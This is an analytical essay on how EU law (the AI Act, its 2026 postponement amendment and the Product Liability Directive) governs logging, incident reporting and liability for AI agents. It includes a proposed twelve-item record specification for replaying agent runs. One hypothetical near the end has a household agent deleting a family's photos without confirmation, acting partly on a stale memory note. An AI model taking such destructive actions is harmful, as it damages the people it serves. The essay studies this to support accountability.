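An outside language model does the attribution, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often it is right. Over five rounds of training, the rate of confirmed failures in a fixed simulation test fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Engineers also changed the scaffold between versions, so the improvement doesn't establish that the system identified the right components.

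## What EU law lets an auditor find out

Regulators and courts can sometimes make a company publish an agent's logs, though outsiders can't. The main EU law on such records is the AI Act of 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, one reason for the Act is that people often can't find out why an AI system took a particular action, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect.

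Most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on loans, jobs and public benefits. These include a bank's loan agent but not a shop's refund agent. Suppose a loan agent advises a bank to refuse an applicant, and a loan officer follows the advice. The agent's memory store held a false note that the applicant had missed a payment, and its credit-register tool returned the debts of someone else with the same name. An auditor wants to know which input caused the refusal.

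### A diagram and a log

Article 11 of the Act requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. The most relevant item is a description of how software components "build on or feed into each other". Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Mahale points out that the description covers the system in general, and that neither the documentation nor the logs have to show how the components interacted on a particular occasion.

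The provider, the company that developed the system, decides how detailed the log is. The log must serve three purposes: identifying risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and helping the organization that uses the system to monitor it. All three concern the system as a whole. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For the loan agent, it might be enough to log when the application arrived, what the agent advised and what the officer decided.

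With only these records, the auditor couldn't complete any of the three methods. The Annex IV description would supply variables for a causal model, but the Halpern–Pearl definition also requires the values those variables had in the real run. Even if the provider had chosen to log both bad inputs, the auditor would have to guess the equation linking them to the refusal. The log of a single run can't show whether the refusal required both bad inputs, which would give each a degree of responsibility of 1, or whether either was enough, which would give each 1/2.

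Shapley values for the two inputs require the outcomes of four combinations, but the log contains only one. Annex IV also requires test reports, but these describe the agent's general performance. Replay requires the agent's prompts, memory contents and tool results, but the Act does not explicitly require the log to include any of them.

A provider may also delete the log before an auditor needs it. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years but the logs for only six months, and only those logs under their control. For example, a hiring agent could act on a false note after its provider had lawfully deleted the log of how the note arose. Banks keep these logs under financial record-keeping rules, which were not designed for tracing causes.

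A technical standard could fill some of these gaps. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its *Official Journal*, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. But the Commission's request for a logging standard only requires it to cover everything in Article 12, which leaves the contents of the log open. Mahale found no published reference to such a standard. A draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. It may require more detail than the Act does, but drafts at this stage are not public.

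### Which duties apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the start of the documentation and logging duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), including loan agents, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products. One stated reason is the late arrival of standards. Du and Chen describe the logging duty as already in force, but the EU postponed it before it applied.

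Many systems may never have to comply. The duties apply to a loan agent put on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, or Article 73, which requires providers to report and investigate serious incidents. Mahale treats both as in force since 2 August 2026. On that reading, companies must explain decisions and investigate incidents for sixteen months before they are required to keep the records.

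The amended text makes this less certain. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. Article 111(2) also limits how the whole Act, not just its logging duties, applies to high-risk systems already on the market by then. Read literally, it exempts today's loan agents from Articles 73 and 86 unless their design later changes significantly. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the uses listed in Annex III, and that lawmakers meant the exemption as a grace period for design requirements. Until a court or the Commission settles this, applicants can't be sure they have the Article 86 right.

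### An explanation and an investigation

If Article 86 applies, the bank must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank could reply that an officer relied on the agent's advice, and that the main reason for the refusal was a debt in the credit register. This would help the applicant get the register corrected. But if the false note is enough for a refusal by itself, the agent would advise refusal again. Article 86 doesn't require the bank to explain how the agent produced its advice, and it places no duty on the software company that built the agent.

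Article 73 comes closer to a causal investigation. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

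The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on the draft until November 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, an indirect causal link between an AI system and the harm is enough to require a report under the draft. For example, an AI system might misread a medical image and a doctor might then give the wrong treatment. The doctor's decision doesn't remove the duty to report. Similarly, on the Halpern–Pearl definition, the misreading and the doctor's decision would both be causes if changing either would have prevented the harm. But the guidance concerns only whether the AI system as a whole contributed, not which component did.

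After reporting, the provider must investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting the false note from the loan agent's live memory could break this rule, but replaying the run on a separate copy should not if it leaves the original records unchanged.

### Who can demand the records

National authorities will be able to demand the logs from the same postponed date as the logging duty takes effect. They will also be able to request source code if the documentation and data prove insufficient. The code would show how the scaffold combines its inputs, but not what those inputs were on the day of the refusal.

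The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over some systems. It can order a company to give access to an AI system, explain it and retain data, and it can appoint outside auditors. In general, these powers cover agents whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms or search engines. They would not cover the loan agent if a software company built it on another company's model. An order to retain data can't recover random draws or tool results that nobody saved.

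Another obstacle is that an agent's components can come from different suppliers. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers of models, tools and other components on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act doesn't require the provider to trace a failure to a component, so the agreement need not cover the evidence needed to do that.

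In 2026 the European Union added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes that describes which technologies a certification body may assess. The addition doesn't change what an agent's log must contain.

### Twelve records that would make replay possible

Mahale proposes twelve requirements in three cumulative levels.

| Level | What to record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
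| 1 | The order of steps and which outputs each step used | The investigator can't hold earlier steps fixed |
| 1 | The type of each step, such as a model call or memory write | The investigator can't tell which changes make sense |
| 1 | Every input and output | There is no real value to compare with a replacement |
| 1 | The outcome rule, with no model call in it | A model's randomness affects the measured outcome |
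| 2 | The key behind each random draw | The altered run gets different luck |
| 2 | The probabilities of the model's possible outputs | The two runs diverge more often than necessary |
| 2 | The model, software and hardware versions | A server difference can look like an effect |
| 2 | Whether each tool has side effects | A replay could repeat a payment |
| 2 | The outside data each tool read, and when | The replay tests a different situation |
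| 3 | All of this for as long as the technical documentation | The evidence expires first |
| 3 | A shared identifier, if several companies hold parts of the run | Nobody can put the run back together |
| 3 | The sign of each effect, and how often a ratio was undefined | Opposing effects look like ordinary shares |

All three methods fail without the first level. The Halpern–Pearl definition needs the values from the real run, Shapley values need a fixed outcome to divide, and replay needs a point to restart from. Mahale thinks most monitoring software already reaches this level.

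Without the second level, an investigator can't faithfully replay the original run or compute Shapley values for it that depend on reruns. The investigator can still apply the Halpern–Pearl definition, but only to equations that nobody can check against the agent.

Without the third level, an investigator with a complete record could still use all three methods, but the record may have expired or may lack another company's part. If the credit register's supplier keeps its logs separate, the causal model may not include the register's error as a variable. The analysis would then attribute the failure to another component, as the agent-only analysis did in the case of the missing payment message.

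The list of step types does not include human decisions, though loan officers often make the final choice and an engineer's approval may have mattered in the Amazon outage. An auditor who wanted to consider such decisions would have to add them.

### Why keys can't be added later

Companies must save the random keys when the agent runs, because its output doesn't reveal which random numbers it used. Suppose the sampler chose a token for any random number between 0.4 and 0.7. The log shows only the token, so the number could have been 0.45 or 0.65. If correcting the false note moves the token's range to between 0.2 and 0.5, the sampler would choose the token again with 0.45 but not with 0.65.

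An investigator without the key could try many numbers that fit the log. This would give a probability that the applicant would have got the loan, but not the result for this particular run.

Saving a single seed for the whole run may not be enough. If the altered agent makes one extra model call, it uses an extra random number, and every later decision gets a different number than it did in the original run. Mahale therefore requires each random draw to have a key that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition number. This takes almost no extra work if developers include it from the start. Saving the probabilities is the most demanding requirement, and the bank might need its model supplier's help to save either the keys or the probabilities.

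### Tools that act on the real world

An investigator can rerun a date calculation safely, but rerunning a payment could move money again. Mahale's specification therefore requires each tool to be labelled as free of side effects, safe to repeat, reversible or unsafe. The replay software must block calls to unsafe tools and record each blocked call.

Reusing a tool's recorded response avoids the side effect, but it works only while the altered agent makes the same request. If the real agent refunded $50 and the altered one tries to refund $30, there is no recorded response to the $30 request. The investigator then needs a simulator, and the result depends on how well it imitates the real tool.

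Tools that only read data can also make a replay misleading. If the credit register removes the false debt before the audit, the unchanged agent might approve the loan in a replay with live data. The investigator could then wrongly conclude that the refusal was due to chance.

No company has tried to meet the specification, and Mahale's cost estimates are based on reasoning rather than measurement. Mahale also planned to test whether signals that monitoring tools already use, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, identify the steps that matter, but no live regulated system was available for the test. Keeping an applicant's full prompts for ten years could conflict with data protection law, a question Mahale leaves open.

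### Compensation without naming one component

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, reduces an injured person's need to identify the faulty component. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A directive doesn't normally give people rights against private companies until their country has written it into law, so the new rules may start later in some countries than others.

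The directive lets people claim for injuries, damaged property and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses or discrimination. It would not cover the refused loan or the shop's wrongful refund.

Suppose instead that a household agent deletes a family's photos, and recovering them costs €1,200. The faults are like those of the first refund agent. The model didn't check the folder, the scaffold didn't ask for confirmation, and a stale note and a faulty tool both marked the folder as disposable. The family can sue the maker of the whole agent without working out which part failed. It can also sue the maker of a component whose defect made the agent defective. If several companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them.

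The tool's Shapley value is 1/12, or €100, but its maker could have to pay the family all €1,200 and then seek contributions from the others. The family's claim works more like degrees of responsibility, since several companies can each be fully responsible for the same loss. When the companies later claim against one another, their shares must add up to the total. National law governs those shares, and the directive doesn't prescribe a formula. An outside attacker's contribution doesn't reduce what the family can claim, although adding the attacker to a Shapley calculation could lower the companies' shares.

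The tool's maker could defend itself by arguing that the note would have led to the deletion anyway, so the tool's bug was not a but-for cause. The Halpern–Pearl definition would still count the bug as part of a joint cause, but the directive doesn't define causation, so the result may depend on national law. The maker could also blame the design of the agent, which deleted files without confirmation. The directive exempts a component's maker if the product's design made the product defective.

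### When the evidence is missing

A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut these presumptions.

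A company that has little to disclose because it kept no replayable record also has little evidence for its own defence. In the photo case, a replay might show that the family's own instruction caused the deletion. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to keep detailed records even where the AI Act doesn't require them.

A court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. According to the directive's preamble, this includes cases where a product lacks legally required logging. Claimants can't rely on the AI Act's logging duty at first, since it starts a year or more after the directive.
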